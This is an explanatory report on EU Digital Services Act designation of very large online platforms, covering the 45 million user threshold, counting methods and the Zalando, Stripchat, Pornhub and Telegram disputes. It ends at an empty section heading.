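# Very large online platform designation under the EU Digital Services Act, and what it teaches about the AI Act's systemic-risk tier

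## How the Digital Services Act selects platforms for Commission supervision

The Digital Services Act is a European Union law on companies that carry, store or spread other people's content online, including internet providers, web hosts, marketplaces, app stores, social networks and search engines. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted it in October 2022. All of these companies have a few duties under the law, those that host content have more, and online platforms have more still. The heaviest duties are for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply once the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides to designate a service as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The Commission does most of the supervision of these services itself, while national authorities supervise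 the others.

The Commission cannot examine every site where Europeans post things, so it needs a triage rule that directs scarce supervisory effort to a small share of them. The threshold of 45 million users is one such rule. The Commission has applied it since April 2023, and companies have fought it in the EU courts. The question throughout this report is how well the threshold has worked and how much of the answer applies to artificial intelligence. The Commission also supervises general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, and it identifies those models largely by a single number, the amount of computation used to train them.

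Five questions help in judging a rule of this kind:

1. Is it cheap to apply? If the regulator needs a full investigation just to find out who falls under the rule, the rule has saved nothing.
2. Does it survive challenge? A company on the wrong side of the line will look for a flaw in the method, the data or the law, and it can afford to.
3. Does it catch the greatest risks, or only something easy to count that tends to go along with them?
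4. Does it leave a number of cases that the staff can handle?
5. Does it keep up with change?

Selecting platforms by their number of users is simple because nobody has to measure harm first. For the same reason, it can miss a small service that does a lot of harm or include a large one that does little. Wikipedia, a non-profit encyclopedia, has been on the list since the Commission first published it.

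### Where 45 million comes from

Article 33 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the rule for online platforms and online search engines. An online platform stores information at a user's request and also spreads it to the public. Comments on a social network meet this definition, but the comments section under a newspaper article normally doesn't, because it is a minor feature of something else. An online search engine takes queries on any subject and searches, in principle, all websites.

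Lawmakers chose 45 million because it was 10% of the EU population. In recital 76 (recitals are the numbered explanations before a law's articles), they reasoned that once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact. They called the figure an "operational threshold" and did not tie harm in the recital to 45 million users in particular, rather than 30 million or 60 million.

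The Commission must reset the threshold to 10% of the EU population, rounded to a whole number of millions, if that population rises or falls by 5% or more from its 2020 level, which is about 22 million people. It does this by delegated act, a Commission measure that supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review the Act requires, puts the growth so far at 2.7 million. The European Commission's accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives new countries joining the Union as an example of what could change the threshold. Without a population change on that scale, the threshold is more or less fixed.

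### From a published figure to a designation

As the first step, Article 24 requires providers to publish, at least once every six months, the average monthly number of active recipients (the Act's term for users) of each of their services in the EU. The first deadline was 17 February 2023. The national authority or the Commission can also ask a provider for an up-to-date figure and how it was calculated, and recital 78 allows for more frequent reports where a service is growing fast.

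The Commission then consults the country where the provider is based, or takes into account information that country's authority has already sent. Under Article 33, the Commission must designate the service if its user count is 45 million or more. It cannot leave out a service because it looks harmless or add a dangerous one with 20 million users.

The Commission can base its decision on the figure the provider published, figures it requested, or any other information it has. If it uses anything other than the published figure, it must give the provider ten working days to respond before deciding. A provider cannot avoid designation by failing to publish a figure.

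Some companies were reluctant at first to publish exact user numbers. Table.Media (2023) reported that Google gave its figures to the nearest 100,000, while Amazon and Apple said only whether they were above or below the threshold. Johannes Bahrke, a Commission spokesman, tweeted, "That's not enough. A number is a number." The Commission designated Amazon's store and Apple's App Store two months later, and the European Commission's running list of designated services now shows 181.3 million users for Amazon's store and 123 million for the App Store. The list still shows the travel site Booking.com only as "above 45", with a footnote that leaves open possible enforcement of the duty to publish.

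A platform's extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of its designation. The Commission made its most recent designations on 31 August 2026, when it named ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox. Their deadline, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, is January 2027, so as of early December 2026 the extra duties do not yet apply to them.

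A service qualifies for designation once its average user count over a single six-month period reaches the threshold. To lose the designation, it must stay below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The Commission must then end the designation, but the duties continue for another four months, so a service whose audience shrinks keeps its obligations for at least sixteen months. This delay prevents services near the threshold from moving in and out of supervision with seasonal changes in their audience. Only one service, the adult site Stripchat, has left so far.

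### Who counts as a user

Article 3 broadly defines an active recipient of a platform as anyone who has asked it to host information or has been exposed to information that it hosts and displays. For a search engine, the person must have submitted a query and seen results. Recital 77 makes clear that a person doesn't have to click, comment, buy or register to count.

The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), published shortly before the first deadline, explains who counts as an active recipient. Someone who scrolls through a marketplace without logging in or buying anything counts, as do the trader who posted the listing and a company that advertises on the site. The count is narrower for search engines, because having a website in the index does not by itself make its owner a user of the search engine.

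Providers should also count a person who visits on both a phone and a laptop only once, where possible. They may leave out bots they can identify. A person who only comes across a platform's content incidentally, through another company's links or search index, does not count as a user of that platform.

The phrase "where possible" causes difficulty because a provider usually has to track people to know that two visits come from the same person, and the European Commission's officials wrote that the Act neither requires nor permits tracking for this purpose. The count is therefore partly an estimate for any site that people can read without an account. LinkedIn's entry on the official list gives 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out visits, which can't simply be added together because one person can make several visits. LinkedIn's logged-in users alone exceed the 45 million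 threshold by 200,000.

The natural reading of Article 24 is an average of monthly user counts over six months. A service with 40 million users in each of three months and 52 million in each of the next three would average 46 million, so it would qualify even though it was below the threshold for half the period. But in one answer in their guidance, officials described the people to count as everyone who had engaged at least once in the previous six months. Taken literally, that would give a higher number than an average of monthly counts, because it would include people who came once and never returned.

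The guidance is not binding, and it notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 33 also allows the Commission to set an official counting method by delegated act, and the absence of one matters in the later litigation. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, also went to court over the position of shops that sell their own goods alongside those of outside traders.

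This process takes the regulator little work because providers count their own users, including many providers with no prospect of designation. Airbnb's *Information on average monthly active recipients in the European Union* lists about 33.5 million for August 2023 to January 2024, and LEGO's *EU Digital Services Act information* lists 6,133 for one of its sites over the same months. The Commission made its first 19 designations only 67 days after the first publication deadline, which would have been hard if it had first had to assess how dangerous each service was.

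### What a designated service must do

The central duty is a risk assessment. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, the provider must identify and analyse the systemic risks that come from the design, working or use of its service. Article 34 has four groups of them:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child;
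- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The provider must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. Article 35 lists many measures, mostly optional, including redesigning the interface, changing the recommendation algorithm, moderating content faster and checking users' ages. At least initially, the provider writes the risk assessment and chooses the measures itself.

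An outside auditor checks the result every year, at the provider's expense. The auditor may not have sold the provider other services on the same matters in the previous twelve months, may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years, and may not take a fee that depends on the outcome. The auditor gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the provider has a month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them. The provider must publish the audit report and the risk assessment results, minus confidential passages, within three months of receiving the report. The public may first read a risk assessment more than a year after the provider wrote it, because the annual audit comes before publication.

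Other duties open the service to outside inspection. Designated services that carry advertising must keep a searchable public repository of advertisements, showing the content of each one, who paid for it, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. Each entry stays up until a year after the advertisement last ran. Vetted researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks. For each of its recommender systems, a platform must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of a user's personal data.

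Designated platforms must also have an internal compliance function with direct access to top management and pay a yearly fee towards the cost of supervision. In a crisis, the Commission can require them to take specific action for up to three months.

The Commission can fine a designated provider up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, deliberately or through negligence. The cap is 1% for giving misleading answers or refusing an inspection. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a provider to comply. Designation changes a company's obligations and who can punish it, but not the 6% maximum, because Article 52 sets the same cap on fines by national authorities against any intermediary.

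### Who supervises whom

Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises services established there. Under Article 56, the provider's home country has exclusive power to supervise a service that has not been designated. Once a service is designated, only the Commission can enforce the extra duties that come with designation. The Commission and the home country can both enforce the Act's general duties, such as checking the identity of traders, but the home country can do so only if the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. If a provider has no base in the EU, its home country is the one where its legal representative is located. Roblox has appointed a representative in the Netherlands.

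The home-country rule alone would have divided supervision unevenly among member states. Of the 28 services now on the European Commission's list, 17 come under Ireland, six under the Netherlands, two under Czechia, and one each under Cyprus, Germany and Luxembourg. Without the Commission's role, the Irish authority would be solely responsible for supervising Google's five designated services, Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, TikTok, X, ChatGPT, Temu and Shein, among others.

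The coordinators still have some influence over designated services. A coordinator that sees a service cross the designation threshold must tell the Commission. The coordinator in the provider's home country, which is Ireland for most of the large social networks, decides which researchers get access to internal data.

### The services on the list

The European Commission's press release *Digital Services Act* (2023) named the first 19 designated services on 25 April 2023. Seventeen were platforms: AliExpress, Amazon Store, Apple's App Store, Booking.com, Facebook, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Twitter (now X), Wikipedia, YouTube and Zalando. Two were search engines, Bing and Google Search. Five of the 19 belong to Google because the count is per service, not per company.

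| Date | Change | Users on the Commission's list, in millions | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | First 19 services | Up to 416.6 (YouTube) | 19 |
| 20 December 2023 | Adult sites Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos join | Pornhub above 45, Stripchat now below 45, XVideos 160 | 22 |
| 26 April 2024 | Shein, a fashion marketplace, joins | 108 | 23 |
| 31 May 2024 | Temu, a general marketplace, joins | 75 | 24 |
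| 10 July 2024 | XNXX, an adult site, joins | 45 | 25 |
| 27 May 2025 | Stripchat leaves | Below 45 | 24 |
| 26 January 2026 | WhatsApp joins | 51.7 | 25 |
| 31 August 2026 | ChatGPT joins as a search engine, Reddit and Roblox as platforms | ChatGPT 159.1, Reddit 57.2, Roblox 46.6 | 28 |

Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) also gives a total of 28, made up of 25 platforms and three search engines. The user figures deserve some caution because most come from the providers, and the Commission does not vouch for their methods. Some are also old. The list still has Temu at 75 million, although the company reported about 93.7 million in October 2024. A small change in method could matter for a few services near the 45 million threshold, such as XNXX, which is exactly at it, and Roblox, which is 1.6 million above.

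There is no good count of all the platforms the Commission is choosing from. The Commission estimated around 2020 that the EU's online platforms and other online services included almost 10,000 high-growth small and medium-sized businesses. That estimate leaves out businesses that are not growing fast, and it mixes platforms with other services. By this rough measure, the 28 are fewer than three in every thousand, and the real share is probably smaller.

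The European Commission has nonetheless designated more services than it estimated in its original impact assessment. It acknowledged this in its 2025 review and has designated four more since. Only the enforcement record can show how many cases its staff can pursue.

The review has a decent case on speed, since the designations of Temu and Shein were quick for a law that relies on six-monthly reports. Neither company ran a marketplace in the EU when lawmakers adopted the Act. Temu opened there in April 2023, and the Commission designated it thirteen months later. Shein, previously only a retailer, opened to outside sellers in June 2023. It reported 108 million users in February 2024, and the Commission had designated it by the end of April.

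The Commission concludes more broadly in its review that the threshold is "well calibrated" to catch services that may cause systemic harm. It is assessing its own work, and its argument does not fully support the conclusion. The argument rests on how quickly the designations were made and how many kinds of service they cover, from app stores to adult sites. Evidence about harm would require some comparison with services under 45 million users, which the review does not include.

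Officials were less confident about the categories than about the user threshold, because services increasingly mix functions that the Act treats separately. In their review, they acknowledged that generative AI might make it necessary to reconsider the definitions in the next evaluation, due by 17 November 2027. Nine months later, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

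## Zalando: which visitors count towards the 45 million

On its website, which looks like a single shop, Zalando sells its own goods through a service called Zalando Retail, and outside merchants sell theirs through its Partner Programme. The Digital Services Act's rules for online platforms cover only the outside merchants' side of the business. Zalando was far above 45 million users if every visitor counted, but it said it was well below if only the outside merchants' share of the business counted.

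On 27 June 2023, two months after the Commission designated the site, Zalando asked the General Court to annul the decision. The General Court is the lower of the EU's two courts and the first to hear companies' challenges to Commission decisions. Zalando was the first company to challenge a designation under the Act, according to *Online retailer Zalando bound by strictest EU platform rules* (Kroet, 2025). A German e-commerce association intervened in support of Zalando. The case file in eucrim's *Case T-348/23* lists the European Parliament, the Council and a research institute on the Commission's side. The court dismissed the whole action on 3 September 2025.

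### One site, two kinds of seller

A merchant who sends Zalando photographs and a description of a coat is a user asking it to store and spread information, which makes the site an online platform. When Zalando sells its own coat, it supplies the photographs and description itself, so it is not hosting them for a user. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025) explains that the website is therefore an online platform for the Partner Programme but an ordinary shop for Zalando Retail. Nobody in the case disputed that Zalando Retail falls outside the definition.

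Zalando did dispute that the Partner Programme falls inside it. The company selects its partners, checks what they send, and may rewrite their texts before anything appears on the site. It relied on *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 judgment about an older EU law that protects hosts from liability for illegal material they don't know about. The Court of Justice, the higher EU court, held there that a company loses this protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge or control of its customers' data, because it is then no longer an "intermediary provider". Zalando argued that it was too involved to be an intermediary, which would mean it could not be an online platform of any size.

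The General Court answered that *L'Oréal* was about who deserves protection from liability. The Digital Services Act has its own liability rules and repealed the section of the older law that *L'Oréal* interpreted, so the judgment doesn't determine who counts as an intermediary under the new Act. The judges also found that the information still came at least partly from the merchants, however Zalando edited its presentation. They treated a product listing itself as "information" because the Act's definition of illegal content includes information about the sale of unlawful goods. A listing for a counterfeit bag can therefore be illegal content even if its description is accurate.

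If the answer had been the opposite, any marketplace could have avoided the Act's platform rules by editing its sellers' descriptions.

### 83 million or 31 million

Nobody disputed the total either. Zalando had published it on the first deadline in February 2023: 83.341 million people a month, across both parts of the business. But the Partner Programme accounted for only 37% of the value of everything sold on the site, and Zalando applied that share to its visitors:

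83.341 million × 0.37 = 30.836 million

That is 14 million below the threshold. But 37% is a share of sales value, and the Act counts people who have been exposed to the merchants' information. Someone who looks at a dozen jackets, half of them from partners, and then buys one of Zalando's own has seen six partner offers but adds nothing to the partners' sales. Someone who browses and buys nothing doesn't appear in the sales figures at all. In its summary of the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union notes that shoppers are likely to look at partners' products before choosing one of Zalando's, and that the same web page may show both.

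As a made-up example, suppose that 37% of all product views were of partner goods, and that each view was independent of the one before. If every visitor looked at exactly one product a month, 37% of them would see a partner's offer, which gives Zalando's 30.8 million. If every visitor looked at two, the share who saw at least one partner offer would be 1 − 0.63², or about 60%. That is 50.3 million people, which is above the threshold. With three products it would be 62.5 million. Real shoppers are less random, since someone who only looks at one brand may keep seeing the same seller. Still, Zalando's method gives roughly the right answer only if the typical visitor looks at about one product a month, which is implausible for a clothes shop.

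On its web page about the Act, Zalando also gives a more suitable figure, an average of 27 million customers a month who are "directly exposed" to partners' products. The page does not explain how Zalando calculated this number or what "directly" excludes. If it counts only people who opened a partner's product page, for instance, it would miss those who saw the same item in search results. The Court treated seeing a product's name, maker, description or photograph as exposure.

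### What the Commission could presume

Zalando told the court that it could not identify which of the 83 million had seen partners' information. The site's layout helps explain why. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, it had a single page, with the same text and pictures whoever the seller was. Shoppers learned who was selling only after choosing details such as the size. Someone who looked at a pair of trainers sold by both and left before choosing a size had therefore seen a page that served both sellers.

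The judges held that, in these circumstances, the Commission could presume that all 83.341 million people had seen partners' information. The presumption was rebuttable, meaning that it applied unless Zalando proved otherwise. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's analysis of the ruling, *Zalando v Commission* (2025), Zalando could have counted only the people exposed to partners' offers if it had a reliable way of doing so. It had no such method, so all 83.341 million people counted.

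Zalando's objection to this is serious. The Act allows the Commission to designate a platform that has 45 million users, and an authority would normally have to show that the condition for using its power is met. The figure of 83 million is only an upper limit on the number of people who saw partners' offers, but the Commission treated it as the count and left Zalando to disprove it. Some of the obvious ways to do that are difficult because they involve tracking individual visitors from page to page, which the Commission's own guidance rules out as a way of counting users.

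In the presumption's favour, Zalando, not the Commission, designed the pages that mix the two kinds of offer and holds the records of what people looked at. If the Commission had to prove exposure visitor by visitor, a company could avoid designation by keeping poor records or by making its sellers harder to tell apart. The presumption also probably led to the right result here. To get under the threshold, Zalando needed at least 38 million of its monthly visitors, or 46%, to have seen nothing from an outside merchant. A sales figure can't establish that, and the layout of the site makes it unlikely.

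Zalando also argues that the Commission's position creates a paradox. The Commission says that shoppers can't tell Zalando's content from its partners' content. Zalando replies that if everything on the site looks like its own, then under the older case law everything should count as its own, and the Act should not apply to any of it. The Court's reasoning avoids the contradiction because whether the site is a platform depends on who supplied the information, while who counts as a user depends on what the shopper saw. The reasoning is consistent, but it won't satisfy a retailer that checks every listing, accepts responsibility for what it finds, and still gets the same designation as a site that checks very little.

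### The attack on the rule itself

Zalando also argued that the threshold was unlawful, which would make a designation based on it invalid too. Its first ground was legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them. The Commission had never used its power to set an official counting method, so some companies reported visitors and others reported logged-in customers. Zalando told heise online, in *Classification as VLOP*, that the result was "an incoherent, inconsistent application of the law".

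The judges accepted that the Act leaves providers some choice in how they count users, but they did not think this made it unlawful. One definition has to cover both social networks and online shops, so it leaves some uncertainty. Providers must choose a reliable method that suits their service. A&L Goodbody reads the Court as suggesting that if some providers count badly, the fault lies in how they apply the Act. The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law on the market power of large technology companies, has more detailed instructions for counting a similar group of users, but this did not change the judges' view.

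Zalando also argued that the German text was ambiguous because it refers to users who have their "Sitz", or domicile, in the EU without defining the word. The Court replied that the other language versions make clear that the test is where people are when they see the content. It added that Zalando had counted them this way itself.

The judges were stricter about the direction of mistakes. A provider may overcount, by including bots it can't exclude without tracking people or by counting the same person twice, but it may not leave out real visitors because they refused cookies. The presumption about partners' offers also tends to raise the count. A company close to 45 million is therefore more likely to be designated if its counting method is crude, which gives it some reason to improve the method.

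This doesn't answer Zalando's complaint about comparisons between companies. If one service reports everyone who visits and another reports only people who log in, the Commission can designate the first and miss the second even though their audiences are the same size. Calling the second company's count a breach of the Act helps only if someone checks the count. A&L Goodbody concludes that different providers' figures are not necessarily comparable, and that the ruling arguably reduces the pressure on the Commission to write a common method.

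Zalando's remaining grounds were equal treatment and proportionality. It objected that the Act designates platforms by their number of users alone, regardless of what kind of platform they are or how dangerous they are. Amazon later made the same argument at greater length. Between 25 August and 30 September 2023, Zalando received 414 notices from users about partners' content, on a site with 1.8 million items, and removed something in response to only two of them. Five weeks of complaints can't show how many bad listings went unnoticed, but the figures are consistent with the company's description of a carefully vetted shop.

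The Court asked only whether lawmakers had made a manifest error, which is an easy test for a law to pass, so it didn't need to find that Zalando itself was dangerous. It found that marketplaces in general can spread offers of unsafe or illegal goods to a large part of the population. Zalando had chosen its sellers carefully so far, but it could change that policy while its audience was still above 45 million. The judges also considered that assessing each platform's nature and risks before designating it would be slow and expensive, would delay the extra duties, and would use up staff whom the Commission needs for supervision.

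### The appeal

The Court ordered Zalando to pay the Commission's legal costs as well as its own, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice on 13 November 2025. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds. Zalando argues that it is not an online platform and that the judges misapplied the rules on hosting, wrongly presumed exposure, reversed the burden of proof, breached its rights of defence and undermined legal certainty. The case was still pending on 18 October 2026, when the law professor Steve Peers updated his *Digital Services Act: summary and links* (2026).

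An appeal can raise only points of law, so Zalando can't win by giving the higher court a better visitor count. It has to show that the presumption was unlawful or that the General Court misunderstood what a platform is.

The second route may have become more interesting since the judgment. On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice ruled in *Coyote System*, a case about a French driving app. FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, argues that the ruling guts the older law's protection for hosts. The digital rights group EFF criticises the same court over another case, in which it apparently treated YouTube's review of who may join a programme for video makers as knowledge of illegal content. Both cases concern liability, which the General Court separated from the definition of a platform. If the Court of Justice also separates them, the rulings won't help Zalando escape designation,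 and a retailer that vets its partners could be both liable for their content and supervised as their host.

### Who pays for a number nobody can separate

Unless the appeal succeeds, a provider that can't separate the users who count from those who don't has to accept its total audience as its user count. The ruling matters for other companies too, because many combine retail with a marketplace, Amazon among them, as Annabelle Gawer, a professor of digital economy at the University of Surrey, pointed out to Courthouse News. To avoid having everyone counted, such a company can develop a reliable way to measure who sees outside merchants' offers, or redesign its site to show those offers separately from its own. Both options cost money, and a redesign might also reduce sales.

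More than a third of Zalando's sales came from partners, so the total was probably closer to the truth than the company's own estimate. The presumption would be much harsher on a shop with 50 million monthly visitors and a few outside merchants. Perhaps only a million people would ever see those merchants' goods, but if the shop mixed them with its own and could not show who had seen them, the Commission could count all 50 million.

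## Pornhub, Stripchat and Telegram: when a service's own count is in doubt

Zalando and the Commission agreed on how many people visited Zalando's site, but the Commission disagreed about visitor numbers with the owners of Pornhub, where verified users upload adult videos, and Stripchat, an adult webcam site. Aylo, which runs Pornhub, put the site's EU audience at 33 million a month as of July 2023, and Technius put Stripchat's at 31.8 million. The Commission designated both anyway on 20 December 2023, together with XVideos, whose owner had reported 160 million.

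The European Commission said in its announcement that the designations resulted from its own investigations. According to Euronews (2023), a senior official said that alternative data gave the Commission "reasonable certainty" that both companies' methods were flawed and that both sites had more than 45 million users. Pornhub and Stripchat are the only services on the Commission's list of designated services with a note that the Commission determined their size itself. The list gives Pornhub's user count only as "above 45" million, which is at least 12 million more than Aylo's figure. The July 2026 version still marks both designation decisions as not yet available, so most of the public information about the evidence comes from the court cases.

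### Stripchat's missing visitors

*Statement in Intervention* (Husovec, 2024) gives the fullest account of the Stripchat evidence. Martin Husovec wrote it as the lawyer for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that joined the case on the Commission's side. It is an advocate's account, but he was working from the case file.

According to Husovec, the "alternative" data differed little from Technius's own. Technius had based its count on figures from Similarweb, which estimates traffic to other companies' websites. It then made a deduction for "bounces", which in web statistics usually means visits that end after a single page. Technius complained in court that the Commission had chosen Similarweb's method and ought to justify it. Husovec answers that Technius chose the method and that the Commission accepted all of it except the deduction.

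The Commission put Stripchat's real audience at about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*, so Technius had deducted about 30 million people, or 49%. The Commission needed only 13.2 million of them, or 44%, to count for Stripchat to reach 45 million.

The Act doesn't require a click for someone to count as an active recipient. A person who opens Stripchat's front page, looks at the previews and leaves counts because they have seen what the site displays. The case for excluding people who turn back at an age warning before seeing anything is stronger, but a bounce rate doesn't separate them from other visitors who leave quickly.

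The deduction also looks wrong arithmetically, because the bounce rate is a share of visits and the threshold is a number of people. Someone who leaves at once on one visit may stay on the next. If 49% of visits are bounces and everyone makes two independent visits a month, only 0.49², or 24%, of visitors would bounce both times. Even if bounces shouldn't count at all, removing those visitors from 62 million leaves about 47 million, which is still above the threshold.

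The General Court accepted the Commission's method and dismissed the case on 14 October 2026. The judgment's headings, in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), show that Technius also complained about legal certainty, equal treatment, insufficient reasons and its right to be heard. On legal certainty it objected, like Zalando, to the lack of an official counting method. Husovec, on the Commission's side of the case, replied that the Commission could hardly have written a universal method in the first months of a new law. He concedes, however, that it ought to prepare a delegated act once it has the evidence. eucrim's *Case T-058/24* records that the same court had already required a delegated act in 2025 for a different purpose, dividing supervision costs among platforms.

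Technius also argued that Stripchat was the wrong kind of site for these rules because it has "no political discussions, echo chambers or issues of free speech". Husovec pointed to other risks on the Act's list, such as sexual images published without consent and child abuse. He added that a site with few risks would have less to do after designation, because the duty to reduce risks depends on how severe and likely they are. It would still have to pay for the annual audit and other paperwork.

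### From devices to people

Double counting is a separate problem from bounces. A website's server receives requests from browsers and apps, and the provider has to work out how many people are behind them. Accounts are the best guide where people log in. For everyone else, providers commonly rely on cookies, small files that let a site recognise a browser that has visited before. Outside firms usually record the behaviour of a sample of people or devices and scale the results up to the whole population.

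A hypothetical site has three users: Anna, who opens it on her phone, laptop and tablet, and Ben and Carla, who each use only a phone. A count of devices gives five, because it includes Anna three times.

On a larger site, let *N* be the real number of people, and let a share *s* of them use three devices while everyone else uses one. The device count is then:

*N* × (1 + 2*s*)

Counting each device as a separate person can put a service with 40 million real users over the 45 million threshold. If 5% of those users use three devices and the rest use one, the count is 44 million, and if 10% use three, it is 48 million. The count reaches exactly 45 million at 6.25%, or one user in sixteen.

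The same formula shows how much double counting would explain the dispute over Pornhub. If 33 million people used the site, a device count would reach about 45 million if 18% of them used three devices and the rest used one. That isn't absurd, so Aylo's figure could be right even if an outside estimate made in good faith came out above the threshold. Aylo's figure could also be wrong for an ordinary reason, such as leaving out visitors who refuse cookies.

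Users are probably harder to count on adult sites than on most others. Many visitors have no account, and some use private browsing windows, which delete their cookies when closed. One person who visits on ten evenings may look like ten people. Other errors lower the count. Two people who share a laptop look like one, and a visitor in Paris who connects through a server in New York may not appear to be in the EU.

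The Zalando judgment tolerates double counting that only tracking could prevent. A site with 40 million real users could therefore face extra duties because it cannot tell when the same person visits on both a phone and a tablet.

An error in a service's user count matters more when the count is close to the threshold of 45 million. At 62 million, Stripchat would have been above the threshold even if its count had been off by 10% in either direction. A service at 41 million would cross it if its count were corrected upward by 10%, to 45.1 million.

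### The three cases still pending

All four adult sites the Commission has designated went to the General Court. All except Stripchat were still waiting for judgment when Peers updated his summary on 18 October 2026.

| Service | Provider | Provider's count, in millions | Commission's own count, in millions | Court action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripchat | Technius | 31.8 | About 62 | Dismissed October 2026 |
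| Pornhub | Aylo | 33 | Above 45 | Pending |
| XVideos | WebGroup Czech Republic | 160 | None listed | Pending |
| XNXX | NKL Associates | 45 | None listed | Pending |

Aylo filed its action on 1 March 2024. By then its published figure had fallen to 32 million, and the company told the press that the Commission had designated Pornhub "despite the extensive data and methodology explanations" it had supplied, according to Brussels Signal's *Pornhub puts up stiff opposition to EC over size measurement* (2024). Three of its four legal arguments concern Article 33, on designation. This case may be harder for the Commission than Stripchat's. If Aylo's figure comes from its own records, the judges will have to decide how good an outside estimate must be to displace them. That question hardly arose in Stripchat's case, where both sides used Similarweb.

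WebGroup's case can't depend on small corrections, because XVideos is at more than three times the threshold by its owner's report. But a small correction would matter for XNXX, whose 45 million users put it exactly at the threshold. The Commission called that figure "above" the threshold, according to DW's *EU designates XNXX a very large online platform under DSA* (2024). Exactly 45 million is enough for designation, but if the count was even 1% too high, XNXX should not have qualified.

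Aylo and WebGroup also asked the court to suspend their duty to publish a repository of advertisements while their cases were pending. The General Court's *Aylo Freesites v Commission* (2024) records that Aylo was willing to compile the repository and show it to regulators and vetted researchers. It objected only to publication, which it said would reveal its strategy to competitors and drive advertisers to other sites. The court's president thought the argument serious enough for a full examination but refused to suspend the duty. According to A&L Goodbody's *EU Courts again refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* (2024), he refused WebGroup as well, and both decisions followed an earlier ruling against Amazon on the same point. Aylo lost its appeal in September 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice dismissed Aylo appeal in lawsuit challenging designation*,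 and WebGroup lost its own in February 2025.

A provider that disputes its count must therefore meet the extra duties until the court rules, which took 34 months from designation in Stripchat's case. If Aylo wins, it will have spent years under rules that should never have applied to it. Suspending the duties during a lawsuit would be worse for supervision, because any provider near the threshold could delay them for years by suing.

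### Telegram's missing figure

Telegram combines private messaging with public channels that any user can follow. It reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold*, so growth of less than 10% would have taken it over the designation threshold. Commission officials doubted the number. They were discussing both the user count and how to define the service with the company, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Knobloch's *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram*.

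Telegram's next figure was due in August 2024, but the company said only that it was well under the threshold and gave no number. The European Conservative's *Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels* quotes the reply of Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman: "What we are asking for is a precise figure." Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* reported that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had meanwhile begun a technical investigation to work out the true number. Regnier said the Commission had its own systems and calculations for checking a company's data.

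Officials also turned to several web-traffic firms, including Similarweb. *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny* (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) reports Similarweb's estimate that Telegram averaged 50.7 million monthly users between February and July 2024, on Android devices alone and in only seven of the EU's 27 countries. At first glance, that appears to be enough for designation.

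But these were users of the whole app, and people who only exchange private messages don't count. The Commission later confirmed this approach for WhatsApp, relying on the audience of its public Channels feature (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026). For Similarweb's Android users alone to reach 45 million, 89% of them would have had to see a public channel. Including iPhone users and the other twenty countries would lower that share, while correcting for people with two Android devices would raise it. The estimate gave the Commission good reason to ask questions, but it didn't show how many people used the part of Telegram that counts.

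The Commission was also in a weak position to insist on an answer. Telegram's legal representative is in Belgium, so the Belgian Digital Services Coordinator was responsible for enforcing Telegram's duties, including the duty to publish a user figure. The European Conservative noted that the Commission was then pursuing Belgium because the Belgian authority was not fully operational. The Commission depends on published figures to find services large enough for it to supervise, but until it designates a service, a national authority has to enforce the duty to publish them.

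The Commission has not designated Telegram. In a written answer to the European Parliament, it confirmed that Belgium was responsible and said it looks closely at platforms with growing user numbers. Telegram was not on the official list in July 2026, nor among the three services the Commission added that August. It isn't clear whether the Joint Research Centre's work supported Telegram's figure or just failed to disprove it.

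The Stripchat case suggests why the second explanation is at least plausible. The Commission could take Stripchat's own data and add back what Stripchat had removed. For Telegram, it needs the number of people who see public channels, and Telegram holds the best records of that. The Zalando judgment may not help, because it allows the Commission to count a whole audience when the provider can't separate the relevant part. Telegram probably can, since public channels and private chats are in different places in the app.

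When a provider doesn't publish a credible user count, officials have to measure it themselves. They have made at least some effort to do this for Telegram, but haven't designated it. A provider just below the threshold also has little reason to publish a precise figure. Husovec argues that the Commission therefore has a strong duty to check providers' claims about their user numbers, since the public's only real remedy is to sue the Commission for failing to act.

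### How Stripchat left the list

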